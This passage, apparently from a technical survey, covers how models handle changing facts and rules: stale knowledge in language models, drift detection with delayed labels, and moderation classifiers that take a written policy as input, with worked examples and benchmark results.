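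In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that give an outdated answer lack the newer fact or have it but assign the older one a higher probability. They collected 8,746 changes of office holder and asked four openly available models about each, with and without a date. Among the changes for which a model could produce the newer name when given a date, 4.1% to 10.3% were conflicts, in which the older name was more probable without the date and the newer one with it. Putting a date at the start of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Copying the model's internal activity at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one flipped the answer in 72% to 85%, so the model did have the newer fact in these cases. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the volume of older text explains the preference for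 the older name, but they tested this only indirectly. They also failed to build a reliable detector for such conflicts, so a user can't easily tell which undated questions need a date.

The Vietnamese reform produced a much larger effect in current models. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found at least 20 that usually gave the correct new province if the question mentioned the reform. When a question used an old address and didn't mention the reform, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Some of this may be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district can be read as asking about the old map. Claude Opus 5.5's answers fit that explanation, since it mostly gave the new province first when the question used a ward's new name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers don't fit it, since it still gave the old province for 82% of the new ward names that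 had also existed before the reform.

Where the date appeared also mattered. With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. When reasoning was on and the question itself included an "as of" date, 7 of 8 models never gave the old province alone. A developer who supplies the date only in the system prompt may therefore wrongly believe the problem is solved.

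Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, offer a possible reason. They gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). A model's implied present is the year at which the present or future becomes more likely than the past. Across 13 models, it was on average within a year of the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the prompt changed which year models named as current in 94.6% of tests, but shifted their implied present in only 1.7%.

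A model's training data may not end at a single date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 and April 2024 as the date in the model's output. The benchmark's tests detected two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024.

Some researchers limit or divide training data by date instead of pooling it all. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents 12 models, each trained from scratch with a different yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, using about 2,000 hours of processor time per model. A model with a 2019 cutoff is useful for studying what someone could have known that year. But the cutoff only excludes later text, so text from 2009 can still outweigh text from 2019. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a model with separate experts for different periods, which combines the answers of all experts whose periods ended before a document's date. Its simplest version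 gives those experts equal weight, so it still averages across periods.

Further training can also change the period a model assumes when a question is undated, but someone has to supply recent records. Zhao and Zhu briefly trained Gemma-2-9B, an existing Google model, on older records in random order and recent ones in chronological order. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%.

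### What data from before a change cannot show

All these methods learn from past data, which can fit two rules equally well even when those rules imply different answers in the future. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date.

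The jars of MGM-15 can play the part of the emeralds. Let rule A be "MGM-15 is never in schedule I", and rule B "MGM-15 is outside schedule I until 25 August 2026 and inside it from the 26th". The order was public, but a program that learns only from labelled jars is in the same position as someone whom nobody has told. Let D be all the labels from before 26 August. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

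Both rules predict the same labels for that period, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The learner therefore keeps its initial preference between the rules, however many jars it has.

Goodman argued that a rule's simplicity and lack of dates depend on the vocabulary used to state it, so they aren't enough reason to prefer rule A. If "bleen" is defined as the reverse of "grue", somebody who grew up with those two words would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that people are entitled to rely on "green" because they have used it in successful predictions for a long time. That may be a good reason to use "green" for emeralds, but statutes and orders contain dates. The order on MGM-15 has both a starting date and an expiry date, so the correct rule for this substance is a bit like "grue".

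An assumption about how often rules change would help somewhat. If an agency reclassified 5 of 500 comparable substances in a typical year, a learner could start with a 1% chance that any given one will change within the year. That is a reason to check for changes, but it doesn't show which substances will change. Barboza and colleagues discuss another assumption, that a shift usually affects only a few of the mechanisms that produce the data. If so, a learner could update one part of its model and keep the rest, but only after evidence from the new period shows which part is wrong.

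The alternative is to use information from outside the old data. For the school, this could be a recent observation of who is inside. For the drug, it could be the text of the order, if the program can take a rule as input, or new labels. Programs that learn from a stream of cases use new labels to detect changes, and one reliable label from 26 August would be enough to reject rule A.

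## Detecting a change and relearning from a stream of cases

One label is enough to detect a change for MGM-15 because "never in schedule I" allows no exceptions. But most classifiers make mistakes even when nothing has changed. If a model normally gets 5% of its cases wrong, one more wrong answer is weak evidence of a new rule, and somebody has to decide how many extra mistakes to attribute to chance.

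The usual procedure, as Khan and Sadaoui set it out, is a loop. A developer trains a classifier on an initial set of labelled cases and then runs these steps for each new one:

1. The classifier predicts a label.
2. The correct label arrives, and the program records whether the prediction was right.
3. The program updates a statistic, typically the error rate.
4. If the statistic passes a threshold, the program raises an alarm.
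5. After an alarm, the classifier relearns from recent cases and the statistic starts afresh.

Some detectors also have a lower warning threshold, at which the program starts saving cases for relearning. Other methods have no alarms and keep updating the classifier as cases come in. They handle slow change well, but they take more computing time and don't alert anyone that something has changed.

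### How many mistakes it takes

João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004, and researchers still use it as a baseline. Let p_i be the share of mistakes among the first i cases. If mistakes occur independently and at a steady rate, the standard error of that share is

s_i = √(p_i · (1 − p_i) / i)

While nothing changes, p_i + s_i tends to fall, because s_i shrinks as cases accumulate. The program stores p_min and s_min, the values at the point where the sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 · s_min, and an alarm when

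p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

Suppose the council that taxes vacant houses uses a classifier to decide which houses are vacant, and after 1,000 cases the classifier's error rate is 5%. The council then amends its bylaw so that the correct label flips for one case in ten. The classifier still gets 5% of the other cases wrong, but it now gets 95% of the flipped cases wrong, because its old answers to those were right 95% of the time. Its error rate on new cases is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%.

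At the change, p_min is 0.05 and s_min is 0.0069, so the warning threshold is 0.0638 and the alarm threshold is 0.0707. After n more cases, the expected share of mistakes is (50 + 0.14n) / (1,000 + n).

| Further labelled cases | p_i | s_i | p_i + s_i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0069 | 0.0569 | None |
| 82 | 0.0568 | 0.0070 | 0.0639 | Warning |
| 178 | 0.0636 | 0.0071 | 0.0707 | Alarm |

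So DDM needs roughly 180 labelled cases from after the change to raise an alarm. The model gets about 25 of them wrong, compared with 9 at the old error rate. The alarm would come somewhat earlier or later by chance.

DDM detects a change more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate had been 5% over 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the alarm would take about 500 more cases, because the old results dilute the new ones. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, avoids this by adjusting how many past results it uses. It keeps a window of recent results, splits the window in two at many points, and compares the error rates of the older and newer parts. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, it discards the older part. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes small differences easier to detect, and shrinks after a change. In the council's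 case, ADWIN would compare 5% with 14%, whereas DDM compares 5% with 6.4%, the average over old and new results together.

### When the labels come late

Both methods depend on step 2, but in many applications the correct label takes weeks to arrive, a wait called the label delay. At ten cases a day, DDM would collect its 180 labels in 18 days if each arrived at once. If an inspector has to visit each house and the label arrives 30 days after the prediction, collecting them would take 48 days.

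For the first 30 days after the bylaw changes, every label that arrives is for a case from before the change. The measured error rate therefore stays at 5%, while 14% of the answers the council is acting on are wrong. The alarm goes off on about day 48. By then the model has labelled 480 houses, about 67 of them wrongly. Without the delay in labels, it would have labelled 180 by the time of the alarm, about 25 of them wrongly. About 24 of the 67 mistakes would have happened under the old bylaw too, so the change accounts for about 43.

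The harm from delayed labels depends heavily on the data. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) tested 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real streams, for a total of 1,260 runs. On the real streams, they delayed labels by up to 1% of the stream's length. Their score, the geometric mean of the accuracy on each of two classes, fell by more than half for several methods on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, where 1% is about 5,800 cases. The score hardly moved on a stream of credit applications in which ADWIN found no drift. But the number of changes ADWIN found was a poor predictor of the harm. It found 74 in a stream of insect recordings, where delay did almost no harm, and only 45 in Covertype. Awad and Sengar interpret this to mean that the harm depends on how far each change moves the boundary between the classes.

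They also tested a partial remedy. Until a case's label arrives, the model keeps learning from the labels of earlier cases, so it can predict that case again. On Covertype, with a delay of 0.5%, predicting again raised several methods' scores by more than 0.15. It did little on streams without much drift, and occasionally it turned a right answer into a wrong one. It also helps only if somebody can still revise the decision, which is possible for a council's tax bill but not for a military strike.

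Some labels never arrive, and which ones are missing may depend on the model's predictions. A bank that blocks a payment as suspicious often never finds out whether it was fraudulent. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated this with real card transactions. The true label always arrived for payments the model approved, but for only a random 10% of those it flagged. When only the labels that arrived were used, the estimated share of frauds caught was 43 percentage points too low, because most of the caught frauds had no label. Counting each labeled flagged payment ten times removed nearly all of this bias, but only because the chance of a flagged payment being labeled was known exactly. Replacing the missing labels with the model's calibrated probabilities worked about as well when labels arrived promptly, but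 left the estimate 14 points too low when they arrived late.

The bias can instead make a model look better than it is. If an army inspects only the schools that its model flags, it never hears about the occupied ones that the model missed.

### The cost of following gradual change

Many changes are gradual, so there is no single correct date for an alarm. For example, the front advances a little each week, and the share of occupied schools slowly rises. A learner can follow such a change by relearning from the n most recent cases, where n must be large enough to learn a good rule but small enough that the rule isn't outdated.

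Let d be the complexity of the family of models the learner chooses from. Theorists usually measure it by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the family can label in every possible way. For a straight boundary in a space of nine inputs, d is 10. Let Δ be the drift per case, the most that the probability of any event can change from one case to the next. Two errors then add up:

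- Sampling error, from having only n cases, is about √(d/n).
- Drift error is at most about Δn, because a case from n steps ago comes from a distribution that differs from today's by at most Δn.

Setting the two equal gives n = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and putting this back into either term gives an error of order

(dΔ)^(1/3)

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best n is about 1,000 and each term is 0.1.

| Recent cases used | √(d/n) | Δn | Sum |
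|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful. They are also in addition to the error of the best model in the family. Still, an extra error of 10 or 20 percentage points is large for such a slow drift. At 0.0001 per case, the share of occupied schools would take at least 2,800 cases to rise from 2% to 30%. Because the extra error scales with the cube root of the drift rate, halving that error requires a drift eight times slower.

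Label delay increases the drift error, which becomes Δ(n + D) if the newest labelled case is D cases old. The council's delay of 300 cases would add 0.03 here, whatever the value of n.

The result comes from work that David Helmbold and Philip Long began in 1991. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) credits the upper bound to Long in 1998 and the proof that it is tight to Rakesh Barve and Long in 1996. "Tight" means that no learner can achieve a lower order of error in the worst case, which allows labels that no model in the family fits. If some model always fits perfectly, the optimal error falls to order (dΔ)^(1/2), or about 0.03 in the example, according to *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies the intermediate case, where a good linear rule exists but some labels are randomly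 wrong. In principle, the error in this case can still shrink with the square root of Δ. But the paper gives evidence, which rests on an unproved conjecture about computational hardness, that the error of any algorithm fast enough to use can shrink only with the cube root.

Choosing n this way requires knowing Δ, which nobody does in practice. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need to estimate the drift. The algorithm starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window until the latest r cases and the latest 2r differ by more than sampling error. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window, whether the drift was slow, sudden or absent. However, the algorithm must measure how far two samples differ across every model in the family, which can be hard to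 compute.

### Has the rule changed, or only the cases?

A classifier's error rate can rise when the mix of classes changes, even if every correct label stays the same. If a classifier gets 10% of positive cases and 30% of negative cases wrong, its overall error rises from 20% to 28% when positives fall from half of all cases to a tenth. Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier with these error rates and found that such shifts raised DDM's chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points. A detector that tracked accuracy separately for each class, with a separate memory for each, raised no extra false alarms.

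Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, goes further and attaches a diagnosis to the alarm. The method compares an old window of cases with a recent one by training two programs to guess which window a case came from. One program receives only the inputs, while the other also receives the label. If the label improves the guesses, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. With Z standing for the window, the calculation splits the total difference into two parts:

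I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

Here I is mutual information, X is the inputs and Y is the label. The last term is zero under purely virtual drift, however far the inputs have moved. When the two windows barely overlap, there are too few similar cases to tell whether the rule still holds, so the method reports that the windows are incomparable.

Oda tested this on four kinds of artificial stream, each 20,000 cases long and run ten times. The rule changed halfway through in two of them, only the inputs changed in the third, and nothing changed in the fourth.

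| Detector | False alarm rate | Changes missed | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one of the rule-change streams | 56 to 5,320 |
| D3, which uses only inputs | 0% | Every change of rule | 1,000 |
| Oda's method | 0% | None | 500 to 1,650 |

The diagnosis was right in all forty runs, but this is limited evidence because the streams were simple and the method's own designer ran the tests. Oda puts the upper limit on the true rate of wrong diagnoses at about 9%. The benefit is still plausible. Retraining after each alarm used 2,000 labels, and on the stream where only the inputs had changed, it raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Oda's method used no labels on that stream, and on the other streams it matched the gains from retraining. At ten cases a day, the council would need 200 days to collect 2,000 labels.

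Late labels delay the method's detection of a changed rule. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, the method detected the change after 2,300 and 3,300 cases, respectively, instead of 1,300. The delay did not affect detection of changed inputs.

A diagnosis of real drift can also lead to the wrong remedy when an input is missing. If soldiers move into more schools and the model receives only photographs, the recommended response would be to retrain, but retraining doesn't supply the missing information about whether soldiers are in a given school.

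### Detectors on real data

In artificial streams, the time of the change is known. To make it known in real data too, Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each of seven real datasets to break up any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. They compared 14 detectors in 50 trials per dataset and type of change, tuning each detector only on datasets other than the one used to test it. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of cases after the change. For abrupt changes, this limit was between 500 and 2,500 cases.

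The most relevant test is the label swap, in which every case of one class takes the label of another while the inputs stay the same, so only the rule changes. Another test rearranged the inputs and kept the labels unchanged. The scores below are F1 scores for abrupt changes. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | What it monitors | Labels swapped | Inputs rearranged |
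|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| DDM | Errors | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.00 | 0.98 |

SEED scored highest of the 14 detectors on swapped labels, but its score was only 0.37. GMA detected every swap but raised so many false alarms that it scored 0.15. Most detectors did even worse on gradual changes. The classifier in these tests kept learning from every case, so it may have partly adapted to a change before it made enough errors to trigger an alarm. That would make the detectors look worse than they would with a fixed model. On the other hand, every label arrived immediately, which is rare in real systems and may have made the detectors look better.

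### Why a detector without labels misses a change of rule

ABCD(X) scores zero on swapped labels because it monitors only the inputs. Anything computed from the inputs alone has a distribution that depends only on P(X). If a rule changes and P(X) doesn't, that distribution stays the same, so collecting more inputs doesn't help. Monitoring the model's predictions or confidence doesn't help either, because a fixed model computes both from the inputs.

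Companies use such detectors anyway. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express accept this limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* because labelling is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible, and labels bought only to check a model are wasted if the model turns out to be fine. Their method divides the training data, a reference sample and the new cases into batches, then tests whether the new batches lie further from the training data than the reference batches do.

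This is useful when a change in the labels tends to come with a visible change in the inputs. When the front reaches a region, aerial photographs may show craters and empty roads, and a detector could flag these signs before anyone has confirmed that a school is occupied, which would be a reason to investigate. An amended bylaw or a drug order leaves no such traces, so reading the official gazette is quicker than monitoring the data.

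### Why rare changes disappear in the average

The council's example made detection easier for DDM, because one case in ten flipped. If only one in a thousand had flipped, the error rate on new cases would have gone from 5% to 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95 = 5.09%. DDM's alarm threshold after 1,000 cases was 7.07%, so the error rate would reach it only by chance, however long the council waited. The threshold would fall below 5.09% only if the model had first seen about 530,000 cases without a change, which would take 145 years at ten cases a day.

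An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Mistaking a hospital for a barracks counts as much as mistaking a barracks for a warehouse, so a few mistakes of the first kind can go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones.

Tracking each class separately, as Prati and de Faria do, removes some of the dilution but leaves very little data on the rare class. In their simulations, when a classifier's accuracy on positive cases suddenly dropped by 20 percentage points, the detector detected the change in 85% of runs with about 250 positive cases after it, and in 19% with about 25. A window may also contain no cases of the rare class. If the class makes up a share p of cases, the chance of this in a window of W cases is (1 − p)^W, which is 13.5% for one case in 500 and a window of 1,000. If labels arrive 300 cases late, only 700 of the window's cases have labels, and the chance of having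 no labelled example of the class rises to 25%. The chance is higher still when events come in bursts, as military occupations of schools usually do.

Even an alarm that correctly detects a change applies to the stream as a whole. The army would learn that its labels for schools had become less reliable, but somebody would still have to find out which schools had changed.

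## Classifiers that read the rule at the moment of judgment

A drift detector responds to a new rule only after a model has made mistakes under it. The council's detector needed about 180 labelled houses from after the change, even though the council had written the amended bylaw and could have supplied the text on the first day. A classifier that accepts the text as input can apply the new rule to the next house.

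An ordinary classifier computes y = f(x), where x is the case. The rule behind the training labels is built into f, so a new rule requires a new f. A policy-conditioned classifier computes

y = f(x, policy)

where the policy is the text of the rules in force. Developers train f once, on examples that follow many different policies, and whoever runs the system can then edit the text without retraining anything. This also goes further than adding a date to the input. A date helps only if the training data contain labels from that period, whereas a text can describe a rule that nobody has applied yet.

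Most of the research concerns content moderation, in which companies decide which posts and images to block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two privacy policies that conflict over a photo of a passport. A social network's policy blocks any image that shows an identity document, a bank card, a phone number or an address. A bank's policy for identity checks blocks any image that does not show an identity document or bank card. The passport photo is therefore blocked on the social network and allowed at the bank, and the reverse is true of a beach selfie, so a classifier that receives only the image can't be right under both policies.

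The passport is an easier case than the school in one respect, because the photo shows the fact that both policies depend on.

### What goes in and what comes out

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models from Ant Group that check content against a policy rule by rule. The input is a list of active rules and the content to judge, which can include a user's question, images and a chatbot's reply. In its slow mode, the model marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, then gives a verdict with the title of the rule that the content breaks. The verdict is "safe" only if no active rule applies. If an operator leaves out a rule, harmful content that only that rule covers should therefore be judged "safe".

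A named rule lets a moderator check the verdict against the text, but it doesn't prove that the rule produced the verdict. SingGuard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" before any reasoning, and Bai and colleagues were concerned that the reasoning would just justify that first word. So in the final stage of training, they rewarded only the answer after the reasoning. Slow mode, which includes the reasoning, got 74.2% of cases right in a test with changed rules, compared with 72.0% for a mode that skips it, but took 7.28 seconds per case instead of 0.43.

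*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model that reduces the policy to one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers, its output is

e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

and the answer counts as "yes" above 0.5. The training data include pairs in which the text is identical and only the question changes. One example urges someone to set fire to a house while people are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a neighbouring category, so the model can't succeed by detecting that the text is generally harmful. A policy with thirty rules needs thirty such questions, or one very long one.

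NVIDIA's model takes a policy in free text, which can list both permitted and forbidden content. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report an average F1 of 0.85 on two tests with custom policies, against 0.83 for the best competing model. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) and recall (the share of violations caught). The average stayed at 0.85 when the model wrote out its reasoning, so the main use of written reasoning may be to help people audit decisions.

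### The same image under different policies

A good overall score doesn't show that a model uses the policy, so Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark in which the correct answer changes while the image stays the same.

They first separated what an image shows from whether a policy allows it. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, answered factual questions about each image, for example whether it contains a licence plate, a real weapon or a medical setting. The majority answer became the recorded attribute, and all three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers. Each policy exists both as English text, which the model under test receives, and as a short program that runs on the attributes. Part of the program for violence on a social network is:

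block if real graphic violence ∧ ¬(news or history record ∨ combat sport)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The policies cover seven categories of risk, such as nudity, violence and privacy. Every test question comes with seven policies, one from each category, and the correct answer is "block" if at least one of the seven programs blocks the image. Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a particular clause and attribute.

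The benchmark has 2,000 questions about 265 images, and 262 of the images are allowed under some bundles and blocked under others. Half the questions use 16 policies that also appear in the training data for Song and colleagues' own model, PolicyShiftGuard. The other half use 12 policies held out of its training data. People who answered without seeing the labels were right 88% of the time on the first half and 90% on the second.

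The main score uses pairs of questions about the same image and category with opposite correct answers. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both questions right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

| Model | Single answers correct | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a moderation model | 52.2% | 3.2% |
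| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

Three of these models get fewer pairs right than random guessing would, which means they tend to repeat their answer when the policy changes. Size helps somewhat. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL got 27.4% of pairs right, compared with 4.8% for the 7-billion version. Newer general models have replaced the ones in the table and may well do better.

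PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two rounds of extra training. The first used 3,000 examples with the policies in shuffled order and under varying identifiers, so that the model couldn't rely on a rule's position or name. The second used 1,908 pairs, each with one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. To the usual training error, Song and colleagues added the term

max(0, m − [q(x, blocking policy) − q(x, allowing policy)])

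where q is the model's score for the answer "block" and m is a fixed margin. The term is zero only if the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least m. This resembles training on two identical photographs of a school with different entries for "soldiers inside", except that here the policy differs and the facts don't. Without this term, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, so the gain didn't come simply from having more examples.

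The second round raised the share of correct pairs from 57.5% to 70.4% on held-out policies but lowered it from 83.1% to 73.8% on familiar ones. That's probably a good tradeoff for a platform that often rewrites its rules.

### When the training policy wins

The bank's policy was held out of training, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B answered only 15.3% of the privacy questions under it correctly. All four privacy policies in its training data block identity documents, and none blocks an image for lacking something. The model had apparently learned what privacy policies usually forbid. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.0% of the same questions right, so the policy was clear enough to follow. The score for pairs barely reflects this failure, because the held-out half has only one privacy policy, so an image's privacy label can't change there.

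SingGuard's test with changed rules shows where a model still applies its old policy. It has four groups of 500 cases each. Bai and colleagues compared the slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size.

| Under the default policy | Under the active policy | Qwen3-VL-8B correct | SingGuard correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden by a new rule | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Allowed | Allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
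| Forbidden | Allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Allowed | Forbidden by a new rule | 38.0% | 57.0% |

All of the improvement is in enforcing new rules, but SingGuard still missed 43% of the cases where a new rule banned something previously allowed. This is a serious weakness because platforms usually add rules to stop something their existing rules permit.

Specialised training can make a model harder to adapt to a new policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, which its developers trained on a fixed list of harms, on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Its F1 was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it derives from, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

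### Written rules or decided cases

A platform can also convey a policy through its past decisions, much as common-law courts rely on precedent. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on Bluesky. Models received either a written policy of about 3,000 words, with definitions, reasons and detailed rules, or ten past decisions for each type of violation plus ten harmless posts.

The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts with the written policy and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's own moderation system reached 0.22. Human annotators had judged only 2.7% of these posts unsafe, about 27 in all, so the 0.01 difference between the policy and the examples is not meaningful. The examples made commercial models such as Gemini 3.5 about three times as expensive to run, mainly because each query had to include many extra images.

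Typical violations worked best as examples, while the past violations most similar to the new post worked badly because the models then flagged too many posts. One likely reason is that every close match was a violation, so even a harmless post was shown alongside similar posts that Bluesky had penalised.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that avoids this problem by keeping harmless cases in its library too. The system uses no written policy at the moment of judgment. One model extracts a post's suspicious phrases, main claim, topic and manner of expression, and another converts them into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The system then finds the 16 most similar decided cases. Each case counts as a vote for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, with a threshold set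 separately for each case. The post gets the label with the most votes, and if no case passes its threshold, a person decides.

When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which experts had sorted into four risk levels. The new policy added four exemptions, including one for factual statements about a single individual, and changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a model fine-tuned on labelled posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A general model that received the policy as text, without examples, had a precision of about 50% before the change and 46% after it.

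This doesn't show that cases are better than written rules in general. CaseLaw had a library of 40,000 posts that expert moderators had labelled, and with only 1,000 posts its F1 was 64.0% instead of 83.8%. The library also needs considerable upkeep. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the full library needed new labels. Lu and colleagues accurately call the method "training-free", but moderators take on much of the work that retraining would have required.

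Relabelling can also fail because the extraction step stays fixed. A new rule may depend on a fact that the extracted summary leaves out, as the marijuana order of April 2026 depended on the seller's licence. Two posts that now need different labels could then have almost the same vector, and relabelling old cases would not separate them. A written rule at least includes the licence condition, though the model still needs information on whether the seller has a licence.

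### Over-flagging and vague words

Models given only short definitions of Bluesky's labels flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the share of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Shortening a policy to save space may therefore make it stricter in practice.

Shieldstral did much worse on this measure. With Bluesky's full policy, it flagged 34.2% of the random posts. It caught 96% of the unsafe ones, but only 7% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Mistral's corresponding general model flagged 9.7% of the posts. Yet *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' test of adaptability. The difference may be partly because the model trained on short questions, not on policies of 3,000 words. The developers' test also consists of texts that language models wrote, balanced between violations and non-violations.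 On Bluesky, harmless posts outnumber unsafe ones by 36 to 1, so a model that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless posts would raise almost two false alarms for every unsafe post.

Harmless material can also resemble a violation. Singh and colleagues found that Nemotron 3.5's false alarms were concentrated on images of documents, which can look like private records.

Some disagreements come from the policy itself. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same complete policy to two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. In many disputed cases, Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 called it safe and cited an exception. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in these cases, they agreed only 40% of the time.

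A better model wouldn't settle such cases, because the policy doesn't determine one correct answer. Someone has to make the wording more precise or accept that moderators will differ. The law of armed conflict has the same problem with words such as "excessive", and a model given the treaty as input couldn't determine from it how many civilian deaths are too many.

### A clear policy and a missing fact

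A classifier may be unable to apply even a clear policy if the input lacks the necessary context. Whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation before it, and a harmless-looking post may link to a harmful page. Majumdar and colleagues' models judged each post without its thread or the pages it linked to. The annotators also judged posts one at a time, so the scores don't include mistakes that only the rest of the conversation would reveal.

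PolicyShiftBench has a similar gap. Its annotating models labeled attributes only from what was visible in the image, and the rules treat an unresolved attribute as false. For example, the violence policy allows a photo of a wounded soldier if it is a news record, which can depend on who took the photo and where it appeared. If nothing in the picture shows this, the attribute is recorded as absent and the program blocks the photo.

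Treating unknown facts as false may seem cautious, but its effect depends on how someone happened to write the rule. Suppose that a hospital has committed acts harmful to the enemy, that the enemy has warned it to stop, and that the deadline has passed. A programmer could write the condition for losing special protection in either of these ways:

harmful acts ∧ warning ignored

harmful acts ∧ ¬(warning heeded)

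The two versions give the same answer if everyone knows what the hospital did after the warning. If nobody knows, "warning ignored" and "warning heeded" both count as false, so the hospital keeps its protection under the first version and loses it under the second.

Better wording in the policy would still leave the classifier uncertain. A clear policy determines which label fits each possible state of the entity, but not how likely each state is given the input. If soldiers occupy 30 of every 100 schools and a photograph doesn't show whether they are inside, even a model that applies Article 52 perfectly can only estimate a 30% chance that the school is occupied.

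These systems have no good way to report that a fact is missing. SingGuard and Nemotron 3.5 must choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Shieldstral gives a score, but 0.5 could mean that the question is vague, that a fact is missing or that the model is unsure. CaseLaw refers a post to a person when it finds no similar precedent. This detects unusual cases but not incomplete ones. For example, a post showing an ordinary school from the air would resemble thousands of decided cases and get plenty of votes, so CaseLaw wouldn't refer it to a person even if a fact needed to judge it were missing.

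Rules written as programs may allow a partial remedy. Instead of treating an unknown fact as false, a system could run the rule once with the fact true and once with it false. If the answer is the same, nobody needs to establish the fact. For example, the social network blocks the passport photo whether or not a phone number is legible in the background. If the answers differ, the system has identified a fact that someone must find out before classifying the case. Current benchmarks give no credit for identifying such facts. Every case in PolicyShiftBench is either allowed or blocked, and Bai and colleagues count any output other than a verdict as an error, so a model that correctly asked whether soldiers were inside would be marked wrong.

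## Choosing the version of the law that governs the case

A classifier that reads the rule can at best apply the text it receives, so somebody has to supply the right version, which is often not the newest. Suppose a shop sold a jar of MGM-15 on 20 August 2026, six days before the substance entered schedule I, and the case comes to court in 2027. The court has to use the schedule as it stood on the day of the sale.

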